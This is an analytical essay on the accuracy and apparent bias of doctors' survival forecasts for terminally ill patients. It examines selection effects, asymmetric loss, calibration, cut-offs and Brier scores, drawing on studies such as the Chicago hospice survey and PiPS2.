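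Closeness to death is an even worse explanation outside cancer. A quarter of the ventilated patients died within 28 days, yet the staff were too pessimistic. Orlovic and colleagues analysed London urgent care records, which allow a more direct comparison because clinicians used the same categories for every disease. The table includes only people whom clinicians expected to live for "months".

| Diagnosis | Patients given "months" | Died sooner | Lived longer |
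|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 12,934 | 39% | 23% |
| Respiratory disease | 1,686 | 26% | 43% |
| Heart disease | 2,631 | 24% | 49% |
| Dementia or frailty | 5,514 | 21% | 54% |

When clinicians made the same forecast in the same format, they were more often too optimistic about cancer and more often too pessimistic about other diseases. Some survivors were followed only briefly, which may exaggerate the pessimism, especially for the other diseases, because more of those patients were still alive. As with the overall results, the effect is unlikely to be large.

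The typical course of each disease is a plausible explanation. Cancer often ends in a rapid decline, so patients can look fairly well until shortly before they die. People with heart or lung disease have repeated crises and may recover from one that looks fatal. A doctor who relied too heavily on how ill the patient looked that day would overestimate survival in cancer and underestimate it in heart or lung disease. None of these studies tested this directly, but it fits the pessimism in intensive care and the balanced forecasts for cancer outpatients better than closeness to death alone does.

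### How choosing patients can create optimism

Sorting patients by how long they lived can mislead, as in the 2005 Toronto study. Studying only patients who died early can make even an unbiased doctor look optimistic. Suppose a doctor predicts four months for four patients and 12 months for another four.

| Prediction | Actual survival in months | Died before the predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1, 2, 6, 10 | 2 of 4 |
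| 12 months | 3, 6, 18, 30 | 2 of 4 |

Half the patients in each row outlive the prediction, so the doctor is not biased. But suppose a researcher reviews only the three patients who died within three months. They lived 1, 2 and 3 months, and the doctor had predicted 4, 4 and 12. All three predictions were too long, with an average of 6.7 months against an average survival of 2.

A researcher who studied only the other five patients would reach the opposite conclusion, because four of them outlived their predictions. The doctor's forecasts are the same in both samples, and nobody could have known in advance which sample each patient would belong to.

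Statisticians have studied the same problem in economics and weather forecasting, where the public tends to judge forecasters only after a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes that a forecaster could partly foresee. The best possible forecaster had an average error of 0.64. A second forecaster, who added 2.5 to each of the best forecasts, had an average error of 2.51. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the second forecaster had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

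The medical equivalent would be to judge doctors only on patients who died early, which would reward predicting an early death for everyone. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation even if none are discarded. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast instead.

*Prognoses of Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients on the Days Before Death* (Lynn, Harrell and colleagues, 1997) looked back at a statistical model's forecasts for patients in SUPPORT who had died. A week before death, the median patient had a 51% predicted chance of living another two months. On the day before death, the median was still 17%, and for patients with heart failure it was 62%. The paper reports that doctors' estimates were not much different from the model's.

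Those figures look very optimistic because they leave out the patients who had equally poor prospects but lived. In the same study, Zhong and Lynn found that both the doctors' and the model's average forecasts for cancer patients almost matched actual survival.

### Why a hospice cohort is different

In the Chicago hospice study, Christakis and Lamont included everyone admitted over a fixed period, however long they lived, and 38 of the 468 patients in the analysis lived for more than 180 days. Survival this long is not unusual in American hospices. *Rough set theory based prognostic classification models for hospice referral* cites claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, in which 14.9% of hospice patients lived for more than 180 days after enrolling and 28.5% died within 14 days.

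Hospice patients all have short forecasts because hospice is limited to people expected to live six months or less. If forecasts contain random errors, choosing patients by their forecasts tends to make doctors look pessimistic, as in the South Korean study, though it does not make a well-calibrated doctor look biased. The Chicago study also left out some of the earliest deaths. Both the selection and the missing deaths should have made the doctors look less optimistic.

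Despite the six-month rule, however, referring doctors privately predicted that 55 of the patients would live more than 180 days. On average, these predictions were almost 19 times as long as the patient's actual survival. Without them, the study's average ratio would fall from 5.3 to about 3.5.

Selection could still play some part if patients entered hospice because of something their doctors did not know. In her commentary on the study, Julia Smith wrote that most patients arrive during a period of rapid change, often in a crisis. An unbiased doctor who knew about the crisis would shorten the forecast accordingly. But a family or a nurse might notice the decline first, and the Chicago doctors had last examined their patients an average of 14 days before the forecast.

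Accurate predictions came longest after the doctor had last examined the patient, at an average of 19.5 days, compared with 13.8 days for predictions that were too long and 7.5 days for those that were too short. This suggests that outdated information was not the main cause of the optimism, since doctors who had seen their patients most recently should then have been the most accurate.

Glare and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the optimism is real. They grouped terminally ill patients by their doctors' predictions and still found that too few outlived the forecast.

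## Why would a doctor's forecast lean towards survival?

Optimism can enter a doctor's forecast at three stages, according to *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* (Alexander and Christakis, 2008). First, the doctor's beliefs about the patient's chances of surviving to various dates may be too hopeful. Second, the single figure the doctor chooses to sum up those beliefs may lie towards the hopeful end of the range. Third, the doctor may tell the patient an even longer survival time. A forecast that is too long therefore does not prove that the doctor expected the patient to live that long.

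The Chicago hospice survey covered all three stages. Researchers asked doctors for their best single estimate of survival, the figure they would give the patient, and the chance that the patient would be alive after 7, 30, 90, 180 and 360 days. The table shows the first two, as means for all patients (Alexander and Christakis) and medians for cancer patients (Lamont and Christakis).

| | All patients (mean) | Cancer patients (median) |
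|---|---|---|
| Actual survival | 62.2 days | 26 days |
| Doctor's best single estimate | 106.6 days | 75 days |
| Figure the doctor would tell the patient | 116.1 days | 90 days |

In both columns, the estimate the doctor gave the researchers already accounted for about four fifths of the gap between actual survival and the figure for the patient. The difference between that estimate and the figure for the patient may be even smaller than it appears, because the bottom row leaves out patients whose doctors would have refused to give a figure. Among the cancer patients, those doctors had made shorter estimates than the rest, with a mean of 92 days compared with about 106.

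### What the patient would hear

Doctors would have shared their own survival estimate with only 37% of the cancer patients. They would have given 121 patients a different figure. They would have told 85 of these patients a longer survival time than they actually expected, typically by 31 days, and by at least 60 days in 21 cases. They would have told the other 36 a shorter time, typically by 19 days.

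Lamont and Christakis describe these as apparently knowing misstatements but acknowledge that some doctors may have forgotten their first answer. Forgetting could explain part of the pattern. Patients who would have heard a longer figure had the shortest first estimates (mean 81 days), and those who would have heard a shorter figure had the longest (mean 128 days). Two rough guesses about the same patient would tend to differ in this way, because a very low guess is usually followed by a higher one. But rough guessing alone would make the second figure shorter about as often as longer, and it was longer 70% of the time.

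In *Truth in the Most Optimistic Way*, an editorial that accompanied the study, Ubel (2001) doubted that the doctors who would give no figure were hiding anything. The survey had asked them to assume that the patient would follow "the most typical course", and a doctor might guess on those terms without being confident that this patient would be typical. The results give this some support, since doctors who were less than 50% confident in their estimate had more than four times the odds of giving no figure rather than a frank one.

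The most experienced quarter of doctors also had nearly three times the odds of giving no figure. Lamont and Christakis suggest that these doctors may have learned to distrust forecasts, or may have kept a habit from their training in the 1950s and 1960s, when doctors often hid even a cancer diagnosis.

It is less obvious why doctors would tell a patient a shorter figure than their own estimate. Doctors who had referred at least two patients to hospice in the previous quarter had 11 times the odds of doing so, although the confidence interval runs from 3 to 39. Lamont and Christakis suggest that experienced doctors may know they tend to be optimistic and correct for it. However, that would not explain why the same doctors also had about twice the odds of telling a patient a longer figure. Ubel guesses that doctors respond to the patient's mood, encouraging those who seem too gloomy and sobering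 those who seem too hopeful. The researchers did not ask the doctors why they changed their figures.

### When the best forecast is longer than the median

Even a doctor with accurate beliefs could choose a long figure at the second stage because of asymmetric loss, where an error in one direction harms the forecaster more than an equal error in the other. Alexander and Christakis take the idea from economics and cite a study of house valuations in a Californian town in 1965. Assessors there had a reason to aim low, because they lost only the amount of the error if they valued a house too low but risked a long and expensive appeal if they valued it too high.

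Doctors may have a reason to lean towards survival, because a patient who outlives a forecast can complain about it and one who dies early cannot. Ubel describes an oncologist who had given a man six months to live. Seven and a half years later, the man still phoned on the same day every year to shout, "I am still alive, you idiot!" Families can also be angry when a patient does worse than expected. In her commentary on Christakis and Lamont's study, Julia Smith recalled a woman with advanced breast cancer whose bleeding she had expected to reverse. Smith did not discuss resuscitation because she didn't want to frighten her. The woman went into shock that night and doctors put her on a ventilator, which left her husband devastated and angry.

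Suppose a doctor incurs a penalty of u for each day a forecast is too short and o for each day it is too long. Let F(x) be the doctor's estimate of the probability that the patient will die within x days. The doctor is considering whether to lengthen a forecast of x days by one day.

If the patient dies before the forecast date, the extra day adds o to the cost. The probability of this is F(x). If the patient outlives the forecast, the extra day saves u, and the probability of that is 1 − F(x). A later forecast is therefore better as long as u × (1 − F(x)) is greater than o × F(x). The doctor should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

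F(x) = u / (u + o).

The best forecast is the u/(u + o) quantile of the doctor's beliefs, which is the date by which the doctor thinks the patient will have died with that probability. If underprediction and overprediction are equally bad, this is the median. If underprediction is three times as bad, it is the date by which the doctor thinks the patient has a 75% chance of having died.

If survival follows an exponential curve with a median of 24 days, half the patients die in the first 24 days and half of the rest die in the next 24, so 75% have died by day 48. The doctor should therefore predict 48 days, twice the median, even though the doctor's beliefs about survival are accurate.

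| Cost of underprediction relative to overprediction | Quantile | Best forecast | Patients who outlive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 24 days | 50% |
| Twice | 67% | 38 days | 33% |
| Three times | 75% | 48 days | 25% |
| Seven times | 87.5% | 72 days | 12.5% |

If the Chicago doctors' beliefs had been accurate, the share of patients who outlived their forecasts would show how much worse underprediction was than overprediction. That share was between 17% and 37%, because 17% of the forecasts were too short and the 20% counted as accurate could have been slightly too long or slightly too short. Underprediction would then have to be between about 1.7 and 4.9 times as bad as overprediction, which is not implausible.

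But the doctors gave these forecasts to researchers, not to patients, so no patient would complain if they were wrong. Asymmetric loss could explain the forecasts only if doctors carried over a habit from talking with patients, or found it unpleasant to forecast a short survival even in private.

### What counts as a "best estimate"?

Doctors may also have interpreted "best estimate" differently. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that a request for a forecast is meaningful only if the forecaster knows either how errors will be scored or which feature of the distribution to report. The median is best if the penalty for an error grows in proportion to its size, and the mean is best if the penalty grows with the square of its size.

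He illustrates the problem with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew how the simulation worked and always reported the true mean. An "optimist" predicted 5 every day, and a "pessimist" predicted 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest average squared error, but the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error. The optimist did best when errors were divided by the forecast, because dividing the same error by a higher forecast gives a smaller result.

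Even under the usual 33% rule, which counts a forecast as accurate if actual survival is within a third of it, a forecast above the median can do better than the median itself. Suppose again that survival is exponential with a median of 24 days. A forecast of 24 days has a 23% chance of counting as accurate, while a forecast of 36 days has the highest chance, 25%. The Chicago doctors had no reason to aim for this, but the example shows that an overestimate can be the best forecast under a reasonable-sounding test of accuracy.

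Professional economic forecasters also tend to choose hopeful figures. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, compared forecasters' single predictions of growth and inflation with the probabilities they had assigned to different outcomes. Most predictions were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution, but the rest tended to give a more favourable view of the economy. Economists have no patients, so a preference for hopeful figures can arise without a doctor-patient relationship.

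### Looking for asymmetric loss in Chicago

Alexander and Christakis tried to measure the doctors' beliefs separately from their single estimates. They drew a curve through each doctor's five probabilities and found the day when the patient's chance of being alive fell to 50%. That day is the median of the doctor's beliefs, though they call it the mean.

These medians were also too long, so asymmetric loss in the choice of a single figure can't be the whole explanation. Either the doctors were already optimistic when they gave probabilities, or they adjusted the probabilities towards survival as well.

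Alexander and Christakis conclude that doctors became more optimistic when they moved from probabilities to a single estimate, and again when they moved to the figure they would tell the patient. They base this partly on graphs and partly on an asymmetry parameter estimated for each stage. But the printed parameters do not fit the printed formula, under which each should equal the share of patients who died sooner than forecast. The values are 0.20 for the doctors' beliefs, 0.22 for their single estimates and 0.35 for the figures they would tell patients. Christakis and Lamont found that 63% to 83% of patients in the same survey died sooner than the single estimate, so 0.22 cannot be right.

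This value would be plausible as the share of patients who outlived the estimate. But if all three values mean that, optimism fell at each stage, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes and hard to reconcile with doctors' tendency to tell patients longer figures. The means of 106.6 and 116.1 days are a safer guide, and they support a rise in optimism only at the last step, from the single estimate to the figure for the patient.

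The paper also reports a statistical test that strongly rejected symmetric loss for all three kinds of forecast. The test checks whether actual survival depends on the forecast and on whether the patient outlived it, and counts any effect of outliving the forecast as evidence of asymmetry. But patients who outlived their forecasts by definition lived longer, relative to those forecasts, than patients who did not. So given enough patients, the test would reject symmetry for almost any forecaster who made errors in both directions.

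The survey's data would allow a better test. Suppose a doctor predicts 90 days and gives the patient a 40% chance of being alive on day 90. The prediction is then at the 60% quantile of the doctor's own beliefs, which implies that the doctor treats an underprediction as 1.5 times as bad as an overprediction of the same size. This calculation does not depend on when the patient dies, so mistaken beliefs about survival cannot distort it. Alexander and Christakis plotted the single estimates against the medians of the doctors' beliefs, but calculated their asymmetry parameters from actual survival.

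### Which forecasts were most optimistic?

Alexander and Christakis also estimated a parameter for each patient and looked for traits associated with it. Single estimates were more optimistic for women, for patients in better physical condition and for patients with diseases other than cancer. Doctors who had referred more patients to hospice in the previous quarter were less optimistic. There was weaker evidence that doctors were more optimistic about patients who were not white. Together, the 15 traits explained about 14% of the variation.

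Two of these findings fit poorly with Christakis and Lamont's earlier analysis of the same survey. In that analysis, cancer patients were the most likely to receive forecasts that were too long, and women had higher odds than men of receiving a forecast that was too short rather than accurate. The two papers measured error differently and adjusted for different traits, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But because of this mismatch and the problems in the average parameters, the results on individual traits are weak evidence about what causes optimism.

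Whether doctors described themselves as optimists made no clear difference in either paper. In the later one, the estimated effect was smaller than its standard error for all three kinds of forecast. An optimistic temperament therefore does not seem to be the main cause, although it may have a small effect.

### Attachment and experience

Doctors may lean towards survival because they are attached to their patients. Julia Smith wrote of patients she had known for a long time, "We, too, hate to admit that death is near." Alexander and Christakis connect this to an economic theory called emotional agency, in which doctors care about how patients feel as well as about their health. They expected doctors who were closer to their patients to be more optimistic.

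They found that neither the time since the doctor first met the patient nor the number of recent contacts was associated with optimism. In Christakis and Lamont's analysis, doctors who had known their patients longer made more forecasts that were too short. White and colleagues describe another study in which how long a clinician had known the patient did not affect accuracy. These findings give no reason to think that doctors who have known their patients longest are the most optimistic. But time and contact are crude measures of attachment, since a doctor can see a patient for years without becoming close.

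*Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* suggests two other ways personal involvement could affect a forecast. The review draws on research into how people judge their own risks, which found that smokers rate their chance of a smoking-related illness far below the average smoker's. Doctors may similarly deny that a death is near, or believe that their own patients will do better because they receive better care. Researchers could test the second idea by asking doctors about their own patients and about similar patients of other doctors. Stockler and colleagues asked about groups of similar patients but did not ask for a separate forecast for the doctor's own patient.

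Evidence is mixed on whether experience makes doctors' forecasts more accurate. The most experienced doctors in Chicago made fewer forecasts that were too long and fewer that were too short, and the reduction was at least as large for those that were too short. Experience seems to have made them better informed without removing their lean towards survival. But White and colleagues describe a study in which junior doctors were more accurate than consultants. Doctors might learn little about their optimism from experience if they hear mainly from patients who outlive their forecasts, as Ubel's oncologist did.

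### Hope and treatment

Fear of destroying hope is a better-supported explanation for what doctors tell patients. *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* describes interviews with 51 oncologists at Harvard teaching hospitals. Almost three quarters thought that a positive attitude affected the outcome of cancer. Most believed that hopeful patients lived better and coped better with treatment, but not that they lived longer. Most (88%) said they tried to make their patients more optimistic.

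In another set of interviews, two thirds of 32 American doctors who cared for dying patients said they presented information optimistically when they were unsure how the illness would develop. Two thirds also said they altered information if they thought the truth would do serious harm. According to the review, doctors also believe in self-fulfilling prophecies, so they may fear that a bleak forecast will shorten a patient's life.

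The belief that hope prolongs life could influence doctors' forecasts, whether or not it is true. Ubel cites a study in which men with AIDS who refused to believe what was happening lived nine months longer than those who tried to accept what might happen. This does not show that hope prolonged their lives, because men who were already sicker may have found it harder to deny their situation.

Concern about patients' hope could explain why doctors would add days when giving patients a forecast. It explains less directly the much larger overestimate in the forecasts they gave researchers in private.

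Doctors might also overestimate survival to justify treatment. Alexander and Christakis suggest that an optimistic forecast can help commit a doctor to a chosen therapy, but they did not test this. This motive is unlikely in doctors who have already referred their patients to hospice for comfort care. It could still apply when patients are receiving chemotherapy, because their doctors have more reason to hope that treatment will work.

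Early-stage drug trials typically require patients to have at least two or three months to live, so a doctor who wants to enrol a patient has a reason to be optimistic. *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* describes 349 patients with advanced cancer who entered such trials. Their median survival was 6.5 months, and only about 10% died within two months, which suggests that doctors were not enrolling many patients who were about to die. However, the trials also required blood tests and a certain level of physical fitness, which may have excluded those patients regardless of what their doctors predicted.

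### Why the same forecast can have different causes

A single forecast and a date of death cannot show whether the doctor's beliefs were wrong. Three doctors could each predict 48 days for patients whose true median survival is 24 days.

| Median survival the doctor believes in | How the doctor chooses a figure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 24 days | 75% quantile, because underprediction is three times as costly | 48 days |
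| 33 days | Mean | 48 days |
| 48 days | Median | 48 days |

The first doctor has accurate beliefs, the second is somewhat optimistic, and the third believes patients will live twice as long as they do. If survival follows an exponential curve, their forecasts will have exactly the same errors. Teaching the first doctor more about survival would not change the forecast, but asking for the median would correct it. The third doctor would give the same forecast if asked for the median.

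Asking doctors for probabilities or a specific quantile can help separate these cases. Zhong and Lynn found little overall bias when doctors gave probabilities, and the Sydney oncologists were well calibrated when asked for the median. Those results would make sense if much of the optimism came from how doctors chose a single figure. But the Chicago doctors were optimistic in their probabilities too, and the three studies involved different doctors and patients, so the wording of the question may not explain the difference.

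Asymmetric loss is also flexible enough to explain errors in either direction. Surgeons, who tend to predict too many deaths, may suffer more from an unexpected death than from an unexpected recovery. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that one error is worse for the doctor to explain a bias that researchers have already found. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure how badly each kind of error affects a doctor before looking at the forecasts.

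## How can doctors miss most deaths and yet raise few false alarms?

Optimism can produce this pattern. If a doctor rates every patient's risk of death too low, fewer patients will reach any given cut-off for predicting death. The doctor will miss more deaths but raise fewer false alarms, so sensitivity falls and specificity rises. But a doctor who judges every risk correctly can give the same answers, as an invented group of 1,000 patients shows.

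| True risk of death within the period | Patients | Die | Survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 180 | 820 |

Suppose an accurate doctor predicts death for everyone with a risk of 30% or more. An optimistic doctor uses the same cut-off but halves every risk, to 30%, 15% and 2.5%. Only the 100 sickest patients reach the cut-off, so the optimist misses two thirds of the deaths.

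The accurate doctor could also choose to predict death only when the risk is above 50%, and would then name the same 100 patients as the optimist.

| | Accurate doctor, cut-off 30% | Optimist, cut-off 30% | Accurate doctor, cut-off 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to die | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 83% (150 of 180) | 33% (60 of 180) | 33% (60 of 180) |
| Specificity | 70% (570 of 820) | 95% (780 of 820) | 95% (780 of 820) |
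| Positive predictive value | 38% | 60% | 60% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the accurate doctor misses 120 deaths because most deaths occur among patients whose risk of dying is below 50%. The 300 patients with a 30% risk will each probably survive, so "will survive" is the better guess for all of them, but 90 die. The doctor predicts 100 deaths when 180 occur, even though the doctor's percentages imply 180. Predicting too few deaths in a yes/no format is therefore not evidence of optimism.

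The pattern reverses when most patients die. Suppose the doctor moves to a ward with 1,000 much sicker patients, of whom 100 have a 40% risk of death, 300 a 70% risk and 600 a 95% risk. The doctor still estimates these risks accurately and uses a cut-off of 50%, and so predicts 900 deaths when 820 occur. Sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 33%, which makes the doctor seem pessimistic even though the risk estimates are accurate.

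*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes the same trade-off in breast cancer screening. In its example, a radiologist who recalls women with at least a 5% chance of cancer finds 80% of cancers and raises false alarms for 20% of healthy women. With a cut-off of 2%, the radiologist finds 95% of cancers but raises false alarms for 50% of healthy women. Someone who saw only these percentages, without the cut-offs, would need the whole ROC curve to tell whether they came from one radiologist or from two with different skill.

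### The same doctors, asked in three ways

We can test these explanations on real forecasts from PiPS2, the second Prognosis in Palliative care Study. Stone and colleagues analysed predictions for 1,833 people with incurable cancer who had recently been referred to palliative care at 27 sites in England and Wales. Half of the patients died within 45 days. An estimated 431 doctors and 777 nurses took part, most of them from palliative care. Two thirds of the doctors' forecasts were for someone they had known for less than a week, and 13% were for someone they had never met.

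A doctor and a nurse independently predicted how long each patient would live. They first chose between "days" (under 14), "weeks" (14 to 55 days) and "months" (56 days or more), then estimated survival to the nearest week or so, and finally gave the patient's chance of being alive on each of six dates. If they disagreed about the broad category, they discussed the patient and settled on one.

| Days from forecast | Patients who survived | Doctors' average chance of survival | Nurses' average chance of survival |
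|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 95.5% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| 15 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 74.1% |
| 30 | 60.3% | 58.2% | 59.8% |
| 60 | 43.2% | 43.1% | 45.0% |

On average, the doctors' estimates were almost exactly right at 60 days and slightly pessimistic at earlier dates. Yet when they estimated survival in weeks, they predicted that only 122 patients would die within a week, and 94 of them did. Since 251 patients died within a week, the doctors had predicted 37% of the deaths. The nurses predicted 35%.

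The doctors' percentages show that they expected deaths among the patients they hadn't named, but didn't know which of them would die. Their forecasts for 1,809 patients averaged a 16.8% chance of dying within a week, which adds up to about 304 deaths. Only 242 died. Even if the doctors had been certain that all 122 patients they named would die, the other 182 expected deaths would have to come from the remaining 1,687 patients. That is an average risk of about 11% or more, and 9% of them died.

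### Did the averages hide errors that cancelled out?

Stone and colleagues warn that averages over so many clinicians may reflect the "wisdom of crowds" and reveal little about forecasts for individual patients. A companion paper, *Prognostic tools or clinical predictions* (Stone, Vickerstaff and colleagues, 2021), provides a stricter check. It grouped 1,592 of the patients by their estimated chance of surviving 30 days, using the doctor's estimate where there was one and otherwise the nurse's.

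| Stated chance of surviving 30 days | Patients | Survived 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 790 | 674 (85%) |
| 30% to 70% | 593 | 292 (49%) |
| Below 30% | 209 | 49 (23%) |

In each band, the share of patients who survived fell within the stated range. (The paper's discussion gives 17.7% for the lowest band, which does not match its own counts but is also within the range.) The bands are wide, so this check would have revealed a large bias but not a modest one.

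If only the patients in the lowest band count as expected to die, the clinicians foresaw 160 of 577 deaths, a sensitivity of 28%, with a specificity of 95%. If those in the middle band count too, sensitivity rises to 80% and specificity falls to 66%. These results are close to those for the 1,000 invented patients, and the clinicians' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated.

### Moving the cut-off in PiPS2

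The doctors' estimates in weeks show the same trade-off for deaths within seven days. Stone and colleagues published a table comparing these estimates with actual survival, so readers can count a longer estimate as a prediction of death within a week and see how missed deaths and false alarms change. The figures below treat the 24 patients without a doctor's estimate as not predicted to die.

| Estimates counted as predicting death within a week | Deaths foreseen (of 251) | Sensitivity | False alarms (of 1,582) | Specificity | Total errors |
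|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 week | 94 | 37% | 28 | 98% | 185 |
| Up to 2 weeks | 143 | 57% | 93 | 94% | 201 |
| Up to 3 weeks | 166 | 66% | 169 | 89% | 254 |
| Up to 4 weeks | 191 | 76% | 279 | 82% | 339 |

Joining the points for all the estimates gives an AUROC of about 0.87. So the doctors were good at ranking patients by their risk of dying within a week, even though they predicted only a little over a third of the deaths.

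Taking the doctors' estimates literally also produced the fewest errors. Of the 114 patients given two weeks, 49 (43%) died in the first week. The share was 23% among those given three weeks, and lower still for most longer estimates. Only the patients given a week or less were more likely than not to die that week. An unbiased forecaster who had only the doctors' estimates and wanted to be right as often as possible would therefore have predicted death within a week for the same 122 patients.

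Stone and colleagues think it is more useful to ask whether a patient will die within three weeks than in which week. They report that 226 (67%) of the 335 patients whom doctors expected to die within three weeks did so. But this count leaves out 31 of those patients who also died within three weeks, though later than the doctor had predicted. The correct figure is 257 (77%). In total, 563 patients died within three weeks, so the doctors foresaw 46% of the deaths. They raised false alarms for 6% of the patients who lived longer.

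### Days, weeks or months

In its text on the broad categories, the article also mistakenly describes 405 patients as "predicted to survive" for days. Its table shows that 405 patients actually died within days. The doctor and nurse agreed on "days" for only 188 patients, which the study's full report, Stone (2021), confirms.

| What happened | Predicted "days" | Predicted "weeks" | Predicted "months" | All patients |
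|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died within days | 154 | 215 | 36 | 405 |
| Died within weeks | 28 | 321 | 252 | 601 |
| Lived for months | 6 | 160 | 659 | 825 |
| All patients | 188 | 696 | 947 | 1,831 |

For death within 14 days, the agreed predictions had a sensitivity of 38% and a specificity of 98%. For death within 56 days, counting both "days" and "weeks" as predictions of death, sensitivity was 71% and specificity 80%. The clinicians, patients and predictions were the same for both periods. The main difference is that 22% of the patients died within 14 days and 55% within 56, so far more patients had a risk of death above 50% over the longer period.

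Statistical formulas also missed most deaths while raising few false alarms. The study's main purpose was to test two sets of formulas, PiPS-A, which uses clinical observations, and PiPS-B, which also requires blood tests. Stone reports that PiPS-A was well calibrated for survival to 14 days and had an AUROC of 0.825. When the researchers converted its percentages into yes/no predictions at a 50% cut-off, it predicted 159 of 395 deaths within 14 days (40%) and raised 60 false alarms among 1,407 survivors. PiPS-B, whose survival forecasts were slightly too high, predicted 75 of 254 deaths (30%) and raised 42 false alarms among 1,230 survivors.

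The PiPS-A formula missed most of the early deaths because few patients were so ill that they were more likely to die within a fortnight than to survive it. A formula cannot be reluctant to predict death, so misses like these can occur without such reluctance.

By 56 days, in contrast, PiPS-A predicted too many deaths. It predicted 1,119 when 987 occurred, with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 58%. Its survival probabilities for that date were slightly too low, but with a cut-off of 50%, even accurate probabilities would tend to produce too many predictions of death when more than half the patients die.

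The clinicians did not make that switch. They predicted 884 deaths within 56 days, fewer than the 1,006 that occurred. This suggests they leaned slightly towards survival when choosing a category, though not when giving probabilities. On their own, the doctors chose "months" for 52% of patients but gave an average 43% chance of surviving 60 days. Half of these probabilities were 50% or higher, so the doctors may have put patients with even chances in the more hopeful category.

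The estimates in weeks also tended to be too optimistic. Among the 1,255 patients whom doctors expected to die within 12 weeks, 46% died earlier than the period the doctor had chosen and 37% died later. In PiPS2, the same doctors used every format for the same patients, so the formats can be compared directly. The doctors' estimates of survival time were slightly more optimistic than their probabilities, but the difference was far smaller than the optimism in the Chicago hospice study.

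Overall, the clinicians were still at least as accurate as the formulas. In *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)*, their agreed categories were right for 62% of the patients whom PiPS-A could assess, compared with 56% for PiPS-A. For patients with blood tests, clinicians and PiPS-B were both right 61% of the time.

### What the Brier scores add

The doctors' Brier score, the average squared error of their probability forecasts, was 0.070 at seven days and 0.183 at 60 days. The nurses' scores were slightly worse at every date. These scores are hard to interpret alone because a low score is easy to achieve when nearly everyone survives.

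Stone and colleagues therefore also reported an index of prediction accuracy. As Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The index of prediction accuracy*, define it, the index compares a forecaster with a benchmark that gives every patient the same probability, the overall survival rate:

index = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / benchmark's Brier score).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does no better than the benchmark scores 0. If a share s of the patients survive, the benchmark's squared error is (1 − s)² for each survivor and s² for each patient who dies. The average over all patients is s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s², which simplifies to s(1 − s). At seven days, 86.3% of the patients had survived, so the benchmark's average squared error is 0.863 × 0.137 = 0.118. The doctors' index should then be 1 − 0.070/0.118, or about 0.41, but the published value is 0.921.

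| Days | Doctors' Brier score | Benchmark's Brier score | Published index | Recomputed index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.984 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.921 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.169 | 0.239 | 0.720 | 0.29 |
| 60 | 0.183 | 0.245 | 0.578 | 0.25 |

The published values almost exactly match those obtained by dividing the Brier score by the survival rate s instead of s(1 − s). With that mistake, a forecaster who knew only the overall survival rate would score 0.975 at one day, so the doctors' 0.984 mostly reflects how few patients die within a day. The corrected values still show that the doctors knew much more than the overall survival rate. Their squared error was about 41% lower than that forecaster's at seven days and 25% lower at 60 days.

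The Brier scores also allow another check for hidden bias, because the full report gives the standard deviation of the doctors' probabilities. The score can be broken down as follows:

Brier score = (average forecast − survival rate)² + variance of forecasts + variance of outcomes − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes.

At seven days, the squared difference between the averages is only 0.001, so overall bias accounts for little of the 0.070. The forecasts have a variance of 0.052 and the outcomes 0.118, which leaves a covariance of about 0.050. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the forecasts gives the slope of a straight line relating outcomes to forecasts. A slope of 1 means that when the forecast chances of survival for two groups of patients differ by ten percentage points, their survival rates also differ by ten points on average.

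Before rounding, the slope is about 0.98 at seven days and 0.85 at 60, so the doctors' 60-day forecasts were a little too extreme. On the fitted line for 60 days, about 83% of patients given a 90% chance of survival survived, as did about 15% of those given a 10% chance. A straight line could still hide errors in part of the range, but neither slope suggests that the doctors systematically underestimated the risk for patients who were close to death.

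### Where should the cut-off be?

A cut-off of 50% makes sense if a missed death and a false alarm are equally bad. Otherwise, the best cut-off depends on how much worse one is than the other. Similar reasoning applies to forecasts of survival time under asymmetric loss, where overestimates and underestimates are not equally bad.

Suppose a patient has a probability p of dying. If the doctor predicts death, the prediction will be a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If the doctor predicts survival, the expected cost is p × C(missed death). Predicting death is better when

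p × C(missed death) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm),

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(missed death)].

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Elkan. If a missed death and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a missed death is three times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed death, a ratio used as an example in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), the cut-off is 80%.

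Among the 1,000 invented patients, a cut-off of 25% means predicting death for the groups at 60% and 30%, just as a cut-off of 30% does.

| | Predict death above 50% | Predict death at 30% or above |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deaths | 120 | 30 |
| False alarms | 40 | 250 |
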